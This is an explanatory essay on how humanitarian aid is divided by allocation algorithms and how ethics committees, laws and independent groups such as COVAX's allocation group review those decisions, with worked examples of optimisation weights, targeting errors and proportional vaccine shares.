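# Algorithmic allocation of humanitarian aid and its review by ethics committees

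## How aid is allocated and what ethics review means

Humanitarian aid is the food, cash, shelter, vaccines and medical care that governments and agencies provide to people in wars, epidemics and disasters. Governments pay for most of it. UN bodies such as the World Food Programme (WFP) and the refugee agency UNHCR deliver much of it, alongside the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement and many non-governmental organisations. The UN's Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) compiles information on needs and publishes joint appeals for money. Those appeals rarely come close to full funding, so someone has to decide which people will not receive aid.

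Agencies now make part of that decision with allocation algorithms, which are fixed procedures that turn data into a recommendation about who gets what. An allocation algorithm can be anything from a one-line formula to a trained machine-learning model. In an ethics review, people who did not produce an allocation rule or decision examine it against stated moral standards. Agencies adopt algorithms largely to act faster and on a larger scale, but a useful review takes time, and people wait for aid while it is under way.

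### The levels at which aid divides

Aid is divided at least three times before it reaches a family: among countries, among areas within a country, and among households within an area.

Donor governments largely decide how aid is divided between countries, because they choose which crises to fund. Clarinval and Biller-Andorno (2014), in *Challenging Operations*, cite earlier research in which donors favoured countries that were closer, suited them politically or exported oil. An algorithm at this level is typically an index that combines figures on deaths, displacement and hunger into one score per crisis, so that officials can compare crises. The resulting sums can differ widely. The UN's plans for 2026 sought $4 billion for three million people in the occupied Palestinian territories and $2.8 billion for 20 million people in Sudan, or roughly $1,330 per person against $140 (Africanews,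 *Global humanitarian crisis worsens, UN seeks $23 Billion for 2026*, 2025).

Costs vary from place to place, so a gap like that does not prove unfairness. Leaning, Spiegel and Crisp (2011), in *Public health equity in refugee situations*, argue that agencies owe every refugee population a decent minimum rather than equal spending, since the same minimum costs more for an elderly population with chronic illness. They also let the minimum vary with what a population is used to, which is harder to accept because it gives more to people who had more before they fled. OCHA does try to correct a small part of the pattern. In October 2026 it released $160 million for 12 of the most underfunded crises (Global Issues, *‘Money alone won’t get us there’*, 2026).

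Within a country, officials compare districts. The annual joint appeal, Humanitarian Action's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025), draws on country teams' national and subnational analyses of needs. The algorithm here may be a severity formula that converts survey results, prices and displacement counts into a score for each district. It may also be a forecast with a trigger, a set value at which aid is released automatically.

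The proxy means test is the usual tool for allocating aid among households. When officials cannot observe a family's income, they record things they can see, such as the roof, the livestock and the number of children, and use a formula to predict the family's welfare. Families whose predicted welfare is below a cut-off qualify. Newer systems make the same kind of prediction from mobile-phone records.

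Two designs recur across these levels. An optimiser searches for the division of aid across the whole group that maximises some total within the budget. A ranking model scores each person separately, and the agency serves people from the top of the list until supplies run out. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers on health care, disasters, organ transplants, homelessness and welfare, and found the optimising design in at least 60 per cent of them.

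Aid is allocated at several levels, which limits what a review of any one level can fix. Even a perfect ranking of households does not help a district that received no food, and a reviewer who sees only household lists cannot change how donors divided aid between countries. Every level also depends on counts made in the field. Heilprin (2026) reports in *Aid cuts erode humanitarian data as U.N. seeks $8B* that funding cuts now put monitoring systems and needs assessments at risk.

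### How short the money is

Humanitarian aid from the main donor governments fell by 35.8 per cent in real terms in 2025, to $15.5 billion, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Their total development aid fell by 23.1 per cent to $174.3 billion, and the United States accounted for three-quarters of that drop. The OECD expects to publish final figures in December 2026. It projects that total development aid will fall by a further 5.8 per cent in 2026. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), which proposes a system for ranking households, quotes this projection directly after the humanitarian figure, although the projection is not for humanitarian aid alone.

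OCHA has responded by defining successively smaller groups: the people in need, the people its plans target, and a priority group within the target. The table compares the figures at the launch of the 2026 appeal with the later OCHA totals cited in the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Alarming lack of funding for lifesaving aid in 2026* (2026).

| | Launch, December 2025 | 24 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
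| People in need | 239 million | 252 million |
| People targeted | 135 million | 143.2 million |
| People in the priority group | 87 million | 88.7 million |
| Requested for all targeted | $33 billion | $33.66 billion |
| Requested for the priority group | $23 billion | $24 billion |
| Received for all targeted | not applicable | $10.23 billion (30.4%) |

Tom Fletcher, who heads OCHA, said at the launch that the selection of the 87 million people rested on "excruciating life and death choices". Half a year earlier, Humanitarian Action's *Inter-Agency Coordinated Appeals* (2025) had put the priority group at 114 million people, requiring $29 billion. Nowak puts funding for 2025 at $12 billion, which is what OCHA had counted by December, but by mid-April 2026 the total on Humanitarian Action (2026) had risen to $15.98 billion, or 35.1 per cent of the request.

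Food aid narrowed in the same way. Humanitarian Action's *Under fire and under pressure* reports that 295 million people were in acute hunger in 2025. Acute hunger means Phase 3 ("crisis") or worse on the five-phase scale that food agencies share. Agencies counted 190 million of these people as in need of aid, set out to reach 104 million, and by mid-year had cut the target to 79.8 million. Arab News' *UN cuts food aid target despite looming hunger crisis* reports that WFP plans to help 91 million people in 2027, out of 266 million in acute hunger. Its target for 2026 was 110 million.

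### What the humanitarian principles settle

Aid agencies already say they share a set of ethical principles, and any reviewer would begin with those. The UN General Assembly endorsed three of them in 1991 and later added a fourth, independence. Humanity is the duty to relieve suffering wherever it occurs and to protect life, health and dignity. Neutrality means that agencies must not take sides in a conflict or a political, racial, religious or ideological dispute. Impartiality means that they must give aid according to need alone, with the most urgent cases first and no discrimination by nationality, race, sex, religion, class or opinion. Independence means that they must keep the aims of an aid operation separate from anyone else's political, economic or military aims.

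Impartiality bears most directly on allocation. It forbids an agency from weighting a formula by ethnicity or by how a district voted. But agencies also hand out aid for reasons other than need. Clarinval and Biller-Andorno describe an organisation that ran a single food distribution in a war zone mainly to win acceptance from local leaders. Its staff believed they were there to feed hungry people, and some said afterwards that they would not have taken the risk had they known. A reviewer who assessed that distribution against need would have assessed it against the wrong purpose.

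The principle is also incomplete. It puts the most urgent cases first but doesn't specify how much weight urgency should get when urgent cases cost more, or how to choose among equally urgent cases when there isn't enough aid for all of them.

### A choice that optimisation cannot make

Suppose an agency has 150 units of food. Sixty households are severely hungry and need 3 units each, and another 150 are moderately hungry and need 1 unit each. Serving everyone would take 330 units, so the agency can serve 50 of the 60 severely hungry households, all 150 of the moderately hungry ones, or a mix of the two.

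Let *x* be the number of severely hungry households served and *y* the number of moderately hungry ones. The budget requires 3*x* + *y* ≤ 150, and an optimiser looks for the *x* and *y* that maximise

*wx* + *y*,

where *w* is the value of relieving one severely hungry household, taking the value of relieving one moderately hungry household as 1. A unit of food yields *w*/3 in the severe group and 1 in the moderate group. So if *w* is above 3, the best plan serves 50 severely hungry households and nobody else. If *w* is below 3, it serves the 150 moderately hungry households and none of the others. At exactly 3, every mixture that spends the whole budget ties, and the software returns whichever one it happens to reach first.

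The choice between the two groups depends on *w*, which is not in the data, though part of it could be. Suppose the agency aims to prevent deaths, and a full ration lowers the chance of a death by 6 percentage points in a severely hungry household and by 1 point in a moderately hungry one. Then *w* is 6, and feeding the severe group prevents 3 deaths on average, against 1.5 for the moderate group. If the first figure were 2 points, the order would flip, with 1 death prevented against 1.5. Nutritionists can supply those numbers, but not the decision to count deaths rather than, say, months of hunger or stunted children, which somebody has to make before the calculation starts.

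Esnaashari and colleagues found that only about a third of the 75 papers they reviewed considered ethical issues in choosing what to optimise. They also cite three possible targets for a ranking: people with the lowest welfare before the allocation, people with the highest welfare after it, and people with the greatest gain. In the example, targeting the lowest welfare selects the severely hungry, while targeting the highest welfare probably selects the moderately hungry, who start from a better position. Targeting the greatest gain could select either group, depending on whether the agency measures gain per household or per unit of food.

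Four rules have serious defenders, and they divide the 150 units very differently.

| Rule | Severely hungry, of 60 | Moderately hungry, of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Need first | 50 served | 0 served |
| Greatest total benefit (each household relieved counts as 1) | 0 served | 150 served |
| Equal shares | 0.71 units each | 0.71 units each |
| Lottery with equal chances | about 27 served on average | about 68 served on average |

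The case for putting need first is that the worst-off person has the strongest claim to aid, whatever it costs to meet. Leaning and colleagues note that philosophers who otherwise disagree about justice all reject the greatest good for the greatest number as the sole test. Dialysis, for example, barely changes a population's health statistics, but it matters a great deal to the patient and to everyone who might one day need it. The opposing worry is that helping the worst-off can use up the whole budget for little improvement while other people's conditions worsen. According to Humanitarian Action's figures, the 2025 cuts may push 13.7 million people from the crisis phase of hunger towards the emergency phase. If an agency serves only today's severe cases, some of the people it leaves out may become severe cases by next season.

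People who favour the greatest total benefit argue that each household's relief matters equally, so a unit of food should go where it relieves the most. Emergency doctors reason this way after a mass-casualty accident. But this rule systematically disadvantages people who are expensive to help, such as those who live far from the road, have a disability or are the hungriest, because the extra cost of reaching them counts against them. Nowak's main warning about aid software is that a machine without moral values will classify the most vulnerable as not cost-effective.

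Equal shares are attractive because nobody has to judge anybody, officials have no discretion to abuse, and neighbours have less to resent. Clarinval and Biller-Andorno describe a headquarters committee whose budget is ten per cent smaller than last year's, and the first option it considers is an even cut to every project. But equal shares don't provide equal relief when needs differ. In the example, 0.71 units covers 71 per cent of what a moderately hungry household needs and 24 per cent of what a severely hungry one needs. Many goods, such as a vaccine dose or a tent, also can't be divided.

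A lottery gives each person the same chance when there are too few places. Officials cannot steer it, and it requires almost no data. However, a draw across all 210 households ignores which ones are starving. A lottery seems much better as a way to break ties. The need-first rule leaves ten severely hungry households without food, and if their claims are no weaker than those of the fifty households that receive it, a draw is fairer than following the order of rows in a spreadsheet.

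Most real systems are mixtures, but choosing the proportions is still a value judgement, just as choosing *w* is.

### Two ways to miss

After an agency decides who qualifies for aid, it may still fail to find those people. Exclusion error is the share of qualifying people who are not selected. Inclusion error is the share of selected people who do not qualify.

If 300 of 1,000 households qualify for aid and an agency selects 300, of which 180 qualify, it has missed 120 qualifying households, an exclusion error of 40 per cent. Another 120 of the 300 it selected do not qualify, an inclusion error of 40 per cent. The two rates are always equal when the agency selects as many households as qualify. Selecting more households trades one error for the other. If the agency selects 500 and reaches 240 of the 300 that qualify, exclusion error falls to 20 per cent and inclusion error rises to 52 per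 cent. Exclusion is the more serious error, because wrongly including a family uses up a ration, while wrongly excluding one leaves it hungry.

These rates are high in practice. Nowak cites a study by Kidd and Athias of 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries, none of which had an exclusion error below 44 per cent. Part of such an error can come from a shortage of places rather than from bad prediction. If 300 households qualify for 100 places, even a perfect ranking leaves out two-thirds of them. To tell whether an algorithm is at fault, an auditor has to compare its result with the best one possible on the same budget.

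What counts as an inclusion or exclusion error also depends on the aim of the allocation rule. Putting a moderately hungry family on the list is an inclusion error if the rule puts the neediest first, but not if it aims to relieve as many households as possible. Accuracy statistics therefore cannot show that an agency chose the right rule.

### Fair procedure as a way around the disagreement

Reasonable people will continue to disagree about *w*. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, proposed that health care can be rationed legitimately despite disagreement about what to decide, if people agree on how to decide it. Leaning and colleagues apply their four conditions for a fair process to refugee health, and the conditions can be applied to an algorithm with little difficulty.

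The first condition is publicity, which means that the people affected must be able to learn the decision and the reasons for it. The agency in the example would have to publish the value it gave *w* and explain why, not merely announce that it uses a model. Publicity has limits, because publishing a scoring formula gives families a reason to hide livestock, and publishing a list of recipients can endanger them in a war.

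The second condition, relevance, requires reasons that rest on evidence and that a wide range of those concerned can accept as fair. The severity of hunger is such a reason, but a donor's interest in oil is not. The third condition requires a way to appeal against a decision and to revise the rule when new facts come in. The fourth, enforcement, requires somebody inside or outside the organisation to ensure that the first three are met.

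Aid agencies are weakest on enforcement. Daniels developed the conditions for a single country with its own courts and legislature, but Leaning and colleagues point out that humanitarian agencies work across many societies, some of them badly governed. Even UNHCR, which has a legal mandate for refugees worldwide, lacks a state's machinery and political legitimacy. Refugees who lose an appeal can rarely sue or vote the decision-makers out.

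A deeper objection is that a fair procedure can still give an unjust result. The agency could set *w* at 1, publish its reasons, consult widely, hear every appeal and submit to an outside monitor. It would then meet all four conditions, yet sixty severely hungry households would get nothing. Defenders of the procedure can answer that the relevance condition would stop the worst rules, but this helps only if those households carry weight in the consultation, which a majority of 150 to 60 does not guarantee. Defenders can also answer that there is no agreed standard of justice by which to call the other rules wrong. That answer is weaker in aid work than in a national health service, because aid agencies have already committed themselves to impartiality, which puts the most urgent cases first. A review body in this field therefore needs a substantive standard as well as a fair process. If the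 standard is adopted beforehand, the body can also identify ethical infractions, meaning decisions or acts that breach it.

### When review can happen

A reviewer can step in at three points, and the timing determines what they can see and what they can still change.

Prior review takes place before an agency uses a rule or model. Reviewers can ask about its aim, its data and the people missing from the data. If they do this before a disaster strikes, the review does not delay food aid. However, they cannot see the actual list of names or foresee a flood that behaves unlike any on record.

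Decision review examines a particular recommendation, or a batch of them, before it takes effect. Reviewers can change or reject the algorithm's recommendation while there is still time to help the person concerned. Delay does the most harm at this stage, and tired reviewers facing long lists may simply approve whatever the algorithm recommends. UNHCR has used a similar process for expensive hospital treatment. Its Exceptional Care Committee, set up during the Iraqi refugee crisis, judges individual cases mainly on prognosis and cost. Leaning and colleagues, two of whom worked for UNHCR, report a recommendation that the committee include at least three health professionals where feasible and settle the medical question before considering cost. They also report that a refusal remains traumatic for the patient, the family and the staff. The committee handles single patients, however, while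 a food programme may have to decide on a million households in a month.

After-the-fact review uses audits, complaints and appeals once the aid has gone out. It does not delay aid, and it is the only kind of review that can measure the exclusion error that actually occurred. It cannot undo a month of missed meals, so its value is in compensating people and correcting the next round.

Prior review has its longest history in medicine. A research ethics committee must approve a study on human beings before it starts. The committee's rules cover research, and most aid distributions do not count as research, so the rules usually don't apply to aid algorithms, even though the committee would seem the natural body to examine them.

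## What existing ethics committees review and what they leave out

A research ethics committee reviews a study's written plan, called a protocol, and can approve it, send it back for changes or reject it. Members check that the study can answer its question, that the risks are reasonable, and that people understand what they are joining and can say no without losing anything. Members come from outside the study because research puts participants at risk partly to benefit future patients, and researchers who want an answer may underestimate that risk.

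*Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies* (Alirol, Kuesel and colleagues, 2017) describes ethics review at the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's ethics committee must approve every study with human participants that WHO funds or supports technically. The Director-General nominates its 27 members, who include specialists in clinical research, social science and law as well as a lay person. They normally meet once a month. Studies that carry no more risk than daily life can get expedited review by two members instead of the whole committee.

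### Faster review in emergencies

Monthly ethics committee meetings are too infrequent for an epidemic, so the Ethics Review Board of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical aid organisation, approves emergency studies in advance. MSF set up the board in 2001 and does not let members have a working relationship with MSF during their term. *Innovations in research ethics governance in humanitarian settings* (Schopper, Dawson and colleagues, 2015) describes the approval process. Researchers pick a question for the next outbreak, such as whether a new rapid test works, and submit a generic protocol before anyone knows where the outbreak will be. Once they know the location, they add the local details and send the final version to the local ethics committee and the MSF board. The MSF board's chair and two members can then decide within 48 hours. If another member challenges their decision,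 the full board is expected to respond within another 24 hours.

MSF has seldom used this advance approval procedure, which saves time only if someone writes the protocol before an emergency. Between 2008, when the board adopted it, and early 2015, researchers used it for rapid tests in a meningitis outbreak and for a study of local views and practices around Ebola. In 2010 the board suggested a generic protocol for treatments in a large Ebola outbreak, but MSF had not acted on the suggestion when Ebola reached West Africa.

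Since 2010, MSF's medical directors have also been able to exempt studies from the board's review if they only analyse clinical data already collected as routine. Among other conditions, such a study must reveal no patient identifiers, carry minimal harm and state its benefit to the programme and the community. By the end of 2013, the directors had exempted 127 studies. They referred six doubtful cases to the board in 2013, and the board agreed with the exemption each time. The MSF Ethics Review Board's *Retrospective analysis of routinely collected clinical data from pre-existing, established programs* (2016) requires the directors to document every exemption and send the board a copy.

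Routine surveys of vaccination, nutrition and deaths follow a similar rule. The board reviews the standard questionnaire once, and field teams can then use it without further review. Adding or removing a question ends the exemption, and surveys on sexual activity, illegal behaviour or mental health never qualify. Schopper and colleagues warn that surveys can cause harm. Population figures, for instance, can make a community a more attractive target for fighters.

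When Ebola spread through West Africa, WHO's ethics committee formed a sub-committee of members who volunteered to review at short notice. The sub-committee had no lay member. The organisers briefed the whole committee on the drugs and vaccines likely to come up, and members started reading files before they were complete. From August 2014 to April 2016, the committee reviewed 24 new protocols and 22 amendments.

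### How long review takes

Four other sources allow these two committees to be compared with national ones. Fallah, Ilesanmi and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical approval processes for research during public health emergencies in Africa*, followed one mpox study through the committees of ten countries. Orievulu, Hinga and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of ethics review processes during public health emergencies*, gathered review times from earlier papers. *Regulator experiences of trials during Ebola epidemics* covers the Democratic Republic of the Congo and other countries, and *Pandemic preparedness and responsiveness of research review committees* covers Kenya.

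| Committee | Occasion | Time to approval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSF board | All proposals, 2010–2013 | 12 weeks on average | Schopper and colleagues |
| MSF board | Ebola, West Africa | More than 30 days | Orievulu and colleagues |
| WHO committee | Ebola, West Africa | 15 working days on average (range 0–32) | Alirol and colleagues |
| University of Kinshasa public health committee | Ebola, DR Congo, 2017 | 1 or 2 days, down from 30 | *Regulator experiences of trials during Ebola epidemics* |
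| DR Congo national committee | Ebola, 2017 and 2018 | 14 days, down from 30 | *Regulator experiences of trials during Ebola epidemics* |
| Kenyan committees | COVID-19 | 11 weeks for new protocols, 8 for amendments | *Pandemic preparedness and responsiveness of research review committees* |
| National committees in ten African countries | Mpox, 2024–2025 | 21 to 76 days | Fallah and colleagues |

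Reviewers account for only part of these times. WHO's committee took 5.8 working days on average to reach a first decision, and the study teams then took 6.9 to respond. When the committee withheld immediate approval, it was usually because protocols contradicted themselves or left out information, or because consent forms were too complicated, problems that had little to do with Ebola.

The mpox study is the closest of these to aid work, because it was a survey of behaviour and social conditions rather than a drug trial. Its coordinators at the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention had a master protocol and ten country versions ready within a month. The median country then took about 38 days to approve the study. Nine of the ten countries charged a fee, Uganda required approval from two bodies, and Rwanda asked for a second submission and a presentation. Yet Uganda had started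 an Ebola vaccine trial three days after declaring an outbreak, with the doses and protocol already prepared. Preparation seems to affect speed more than the study's risk does, though governments probably also push harder for a vaccine than for a questionnaire.

### Why most aid algorithms never reach a committee

Aid algorithms usually fall outside these committees' rules because of how the rules define research. WHO's committee applies the guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, which define research as activity designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. An agency that ranks households for this month's food is trying to feed people in one district, not to learn something that applies elsewhere, so the ranking counts as programme work. *Ethics Without Borders* (2009), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, observed that non-governmental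 organisations collect data mainly to improve their services, not to do research.

Ethics committees review research but not relief work for a principled reason. Researchers ask people to accept risk for the benefit of others, whereas relief workers act for the people in front of them, as doctors do when they write prescriptions without consulting a committee. But this reasoning holds only if the person at risk is also the person the decision is meant to help. When an agency has 300 rations, it leaves out the household ranked 301st so that other households can eat. That household goes without for other people's benefit, much as a research participant accepts risk for others. Somebody would go without under any ranking, but the algorithm determines who, and an ethics reviewer would want to examine that choice.

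Whether a project counts as research also depends on its purpose, which the agency itself declares. Bruno and Haar (2020), in *A systematic literature review of the ethics of conducting research*, examined 52 articles on research in humanitarian crises. They repeat a warning that calling research a "needs assessment" or "monitoring and evaluation" may sideline ethics review. The warning is expert opinion, not a measured rate of evasion. Most agencies probably use such labels in good faith, but the risk to families is the same whether or not they do.

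### A survey, a lottery and a retrained model

Suppose an agency interviews 2,000 households about food, debt and illness so that it can score districts and plan this year's aid. Because the survey is for planning aid, it is not research under the usual definition, even though the interviewers record who is ill and who owes money. Under MSF's rule on standard questionnaires, the survey would go to MSF's ethics board if the questions were new or sensitive, but an agency without a board has no such check. If staff later decide to publish the results, a journal may ask for proof of ethics approval. MSF's board has repeatedly received emergency research this way, as draft papers, too late to change what researchers had done in the field.

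Whether a pilot that randomises aid needs research ethics review depends on its purpose. An agency with 1,000 cash grants and 2,000 eligible households might draw lots to decide who gets one. If it does so only because it is short of grants, no research committee reviews the draw. But if it also interviews winners and losers a year later to learn whether cash reduces hunger in general, it is running an experiment and should seek approval. The draw itself affects the families in the same way in both cases. A committee would ask whether the losers receive less than they would have without the study, and whether a winner can refuse the interviews and keep the money.

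WHO's ethics committee faced a comparable question during an Ebola outbreak. Researchers proposed to randomly assign groups of people around each new patient to be vaccinated either immediately or after 21 days. The committee accepted the delay because these people were at risk but not yet infected, and because the comparison would produce strong evidence about the vaccine. It worried that participants would not understand how the risks differed between the groups. Its approval covered only that trial. Similarly, if an aid agency tests two targeting formulas in an approved pilot and then applies the better one across a country, the national rollout is programme work again and falls outside the pilot's approval.

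It is harder to tell whether retraining a model on beneficiary data requires research review. Suppose the software adjusts its weights each quarter to the latest registration records, and some families move up or down the list. Staff interview nobody and publish nothing. Sheather, Jobanputra and colleagues (2016), in *A Médecins Sans Frontières Ethics Framework for Humanitarian Innovation*, hold that innovation projects using participants' data amount to medical research and should go through research review. But the data are routine, so the project might qualify for the exemption that MSF's medical directors can grant.

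That exemption suits a retrospective study written up as an article, where the main danger is a breach of confidentiality. Retraining a model produces a new list of recipients, so a family can lose its ration even if its data stay confidential. MSF's rule for surveys would be a better starting point. An agency could let staff refit the approved model without a new review, but ask for one whenever they add a data source, change what the model predicts or move the cut-off. Refitting alone can still shift aid away from a group, so someone would also need to compare the lists before and after.

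For innovation projects that involve no participants or personal data, MSF offers a framework that project staff use to assess their own work. Sheather and colleagues argue that full review would be out of proportion to the risks and could stifle useful ideas. Self-assessment may well catch problems early, but it is not an ethics review, because the staff are examining a project they made themselves.

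### Laws, contracts and policies

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring a person to be in charge of an aid algorithm. Point 5 of Annex III classifies an AI system as high-risk if public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use it to decide who qualifies for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce or withdraw that assistance. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly), override the output and stop the system. They can be staff of the organization using the system, as the article does not require an independent committee.

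The Act is binding law, but these duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

Even then the Act will apply to few aid agencies. A charity that chooses recipients for its own programme is not a public authority, so point 5 covers it only if it acts on a government's behalf. An organisation outside the EU comes under the Act mainly if it supplies a system to the EU market or if someone uses the output inside the EU, which is rarely the case for something like a ration list for Chad. UN agencies also have legal immunities that make enforcement against them difficult. The Act also excludes the simplest allocation algorithms, because a formula whose rules people wrote entirely by hand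 does not count as AI.

International humanitarian law requires the parties to a war to let relief through rapidly, and relief must reach civilians without adverse distinction, meaning discrimination on prohibited grounds. Lewis and Wiheba (2026), in *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict*, start from the premise that the law assigns such duties to people, not machines. On their account, an official who relies on a model must still understand the duty, be able to challenge the output and take responsibility for the decision. They offer government lawyers five nonbinding considerations. They know of few public examples of states relying heavily on AI for relief. A reviewer could test a model's recommendation against the ban on adverse distinction, but the law does not require an agency to appoint a reviewer.

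An agency could bind its buyers and suppliers to an ethics review by writing one into its procurement rules and contracts. However, *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), which draws on 70 interviews, concludes that algorithmic features mostly enter agencies through updates and add-ons to products they already have. A process that compares prices at the time of purchase will miss them. *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis* (Nhando, 2026) gives the example of Dropbox, which in 2023 switched on a new setting by default for some paying customers. The setting sent file content to OpenAI when those customers used AI features.

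An agency's own AI policy binds its staff and can require any review the agency chooses. Vinck and Pham (2026), in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, recommend the policy of the International Committee of the Red Cross as a practical framework because it is based on precaution, transparency and accountability. But an agency can rewrite its policy, and a family left off an aid list could rarely enforce that policy in court.

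### How many aid workers have a policy to follow

Few aid workers seem to have an AI policy to follow. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025), written with the non-profit Data Friendly Space, drew on 2,539 respondents in 144 countries and territories. Of these, 93 per cent had used AI tools and 22 per cent reported a formal AI policy in their organisation.

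The sample was self-selected. The two publishers advertised an online questionnaire through their own networks, social media and newsletters in May and June 2025, and anyone who felt connected to the humanitarian sector could answer. About 46 per cent of respondents worked in sub-Saharan Africa and 67 per cent were men. Many used the academy's online courses, and according to the report, respondents were probably more comfortable with technology than aid workers in general. So the 93 per cent is probably too high for the whole workforce. The 22 per cent is a share of respondents, not organisations, so an agency with many respondents counts many times. The report discloses that Data Friendly Space owns an AI platform for aid work.

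A follow-up survey in January 2026, the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), received 1,729 responses. Of these respondents, 95.3 per cent had used AI and 23.3 per cent reported a formal policy. Both surveys had self-selected samples, so the small differences between them may mean nothing. The gaps between types of employer are larger. In UN agencies, 39 per cent of respondents reported a policy, compared with 31 per cent in international non-governmental organisations and 13 per cent in local organisations.

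Most of this use is writing, translation and research with commercial chatbots. Fewer than one in ten respondents used AI for tasks such as machine learning, forecasting or satellite imagery, so the surveys provide little information about who oversees allocation algorithms. But they suggest that chatbots may also influence who gets aid. For example, a programme officer might ask a chatbot which district to serve first, which would leave no fixed rule for anyone to review.

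### Who should sit on a review body

An agency that wants outside scrutiny of its algorithms can take them to an existing research ethics committee or create a separate body.

Research committees already have rules on independence, which are hard to create from scratch. MSF's board can refuse a protocol without its members risking their jobs, and it refused 11 of the 248 it reviewed between 2002 and 2013. Chatham House, a London policy institute, proposes instead that large aid organisations invest in ethical expertise and that smaller ones share it. It cites research that found no established practice among major agencies of using a structured ethical process to work through their dilemmas. It argues that such a process need not add delay, because it would replace unstructured arguments that can last months. In-house ethicists would know the operation and be available at short notice, but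 they would answer to the managers whose plans they might have to oppose.

The need for expertise is a reason to create a separate body, or at least to add new members to existing committees. A committee used to clinical trials may not notice that a model trained on phone records misses families who share a phone. Fallah and colleagues also cite reports from committee members who lack the administrative support and resources to assess complex protocols. The chair of WHO's ethics committee can call in outside experts, and other committees could do the same for statistics or food aid. That would not solve the workload problem, because a food programme produces a new list of recipients every month, while a study needs one approval and perhaps a few amendments.

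Affected people have little voice in either arrangement. When WHO's committee needed to act quickly, it used a sub-committee with no lay member. Ragnet (2024), in *The Democratic Deficit in AI Humanitarian Systems*, calls for local oversight committees with the power to change or reject AI systems. Her main example is the Bidi Bidi refugee settlement in Uganda, where WFP checked identities by fingerprint. The scanners had trouble reading the fingerprints of elderly people and people whose hands were worn by manual labour, and some refugees were refused food. Residents could have predicted this if anyone had asked them. Ragnet rejects the objection that emergencies leave no time for consultation, arguing that a badly fitted system harms the people it is meant to help. That is a good reason to consult people before an emergency, but consultation would still take time once one has begun.

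Including local members carries risks, because the people who speak for a community may belong to its dominant group, and in a civil war the local authorities may be a party to the fighting. MSF normally requires approval from a committee in the country concerned, but its board can waive this where the authorities are persecuting the people MSF is treating. Vinck and Pham worry instead that agencies will consult residents but choose the model and the acceptable level of risk elsewhere. In their view, human review protects people only if reviewers can see the system's inputs and outputs, understand its limits and have the authority to intervene, and if people can appeal. Agencies should not use an algorithm to determine access to aid without these safeguards.

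Who should do the review probably depends on when it takes place. A research committee with added specialists could approve an allocation rule before a disaster, when its independence matters more than speed. OCHA's model review for flood aid in Bangladesh takes place at this stage. Such a committee is poorly suited to handling a complaint from a family that has just been refused food. The family needs someone nearby who speaks its language, can open its record and has the power to put it back on the list.

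## COVAX: a vaccine formula checked by an independent group

COVAX, the international scheme that shared out COVID-19 vaccines from 2020 to 2023, applied decision review to allocations for whole countries. Staff used an algorithm to propose how many doses each country should get, and an independent group was supposed to examine the proposal before it took effect. WHO led the scheme with Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, and CEPI, a fund for vaccine research. COVAX had 193 participants. Donors paid for the doses of 92 lower-income participants, and the rest paid for their own.

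The group's work counts as an ethics review because it checked allocations against a standard of fair sharing that WHO had already adopted, even though the group was not called an ethics committee.

### From proposal to decision

The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *COVAX* (2021) reprints the terms of reference of the Independent Allocation of Vaccines Group, along with notices from WHO and Gavi. A Joint Allocation Taskforce of WHO and Gavi staff ran the algorithm and drafted a proposal listing how many doses each participant would receive over a given period. The proposal then went to the independent group, which WHO had set up in January 2021. Its 12 members served in a personal capacity and could ask the taskforce for clarification and discuss adjustments with it. When they validated a proposal, they had to justify the decision in writing and record any changes they made. WHO's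 deputy director-general then confirmed the allocation and passed it to the Gavi office that ran the scheme.

The group's independence had limits. WHO established it, WHO staff sat on the taskforce whose work it checked, and a WHO official had the final say. Its task was also narrow. Members had to make sure that each proposal was technically sound and used the latest data, but the terms of reference gave them no power to replace the sharing rule that the algorithm applied.

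### The rule of proportional shares

Cooper, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study*, evaluated COVAX for Gavi's board. They trace its sharing rule to a WHO framework. COVAX would first offer every country enough vaccine for the most vulnerable 20 per cent of its people, and no country would receive more until all had been offered that amount. COVAX would allocate these doses in proportion to population, so that coverage rose at the same rate in every country.

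Without the practical constraints, the calculation is short. Take a country with population *P*, where earlier COVAX rounds have already provided vaccine for a share *c* of the people. If the current round is to bring every country up to a common level *t*, this country receives

(*t* − *c*) × *P*

full courses of vaccine, or none if *c* is already above *t*. The taskforce needs the value of *t* at which all these amounts add up to the supply.

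Suppose three countries have 10, 20 and 70 million people, and COVAX has 5 million courses. If no country has received any courses yet, *t* is 5 per cent and the countries get 500,000, 1 million and 3.5 million courses. If an earlier round has already covered 5 per cent of the smallest country, *t* rises to 5.5 per cent. The smallest country gets only 50,000 courses, and the other two get 1.1 million and 3.85 million.

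The actual calculation had more inputs. *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (2023), the evaluation by the consultancy Itad, describes them round by round in its annexes. The manufacturer's licence for one vaccine covered only certain countries. Some countries had opted out of a product, and others had not finished the legal and logistical preparations for receiving it. For the third round, according to Gavi, a country also had to be able to store the Pfizer vaccine at ultra-cold temperatures. Manufacturers shipped in minimum batches, so very small states received more doses per person than the rule would have given them.

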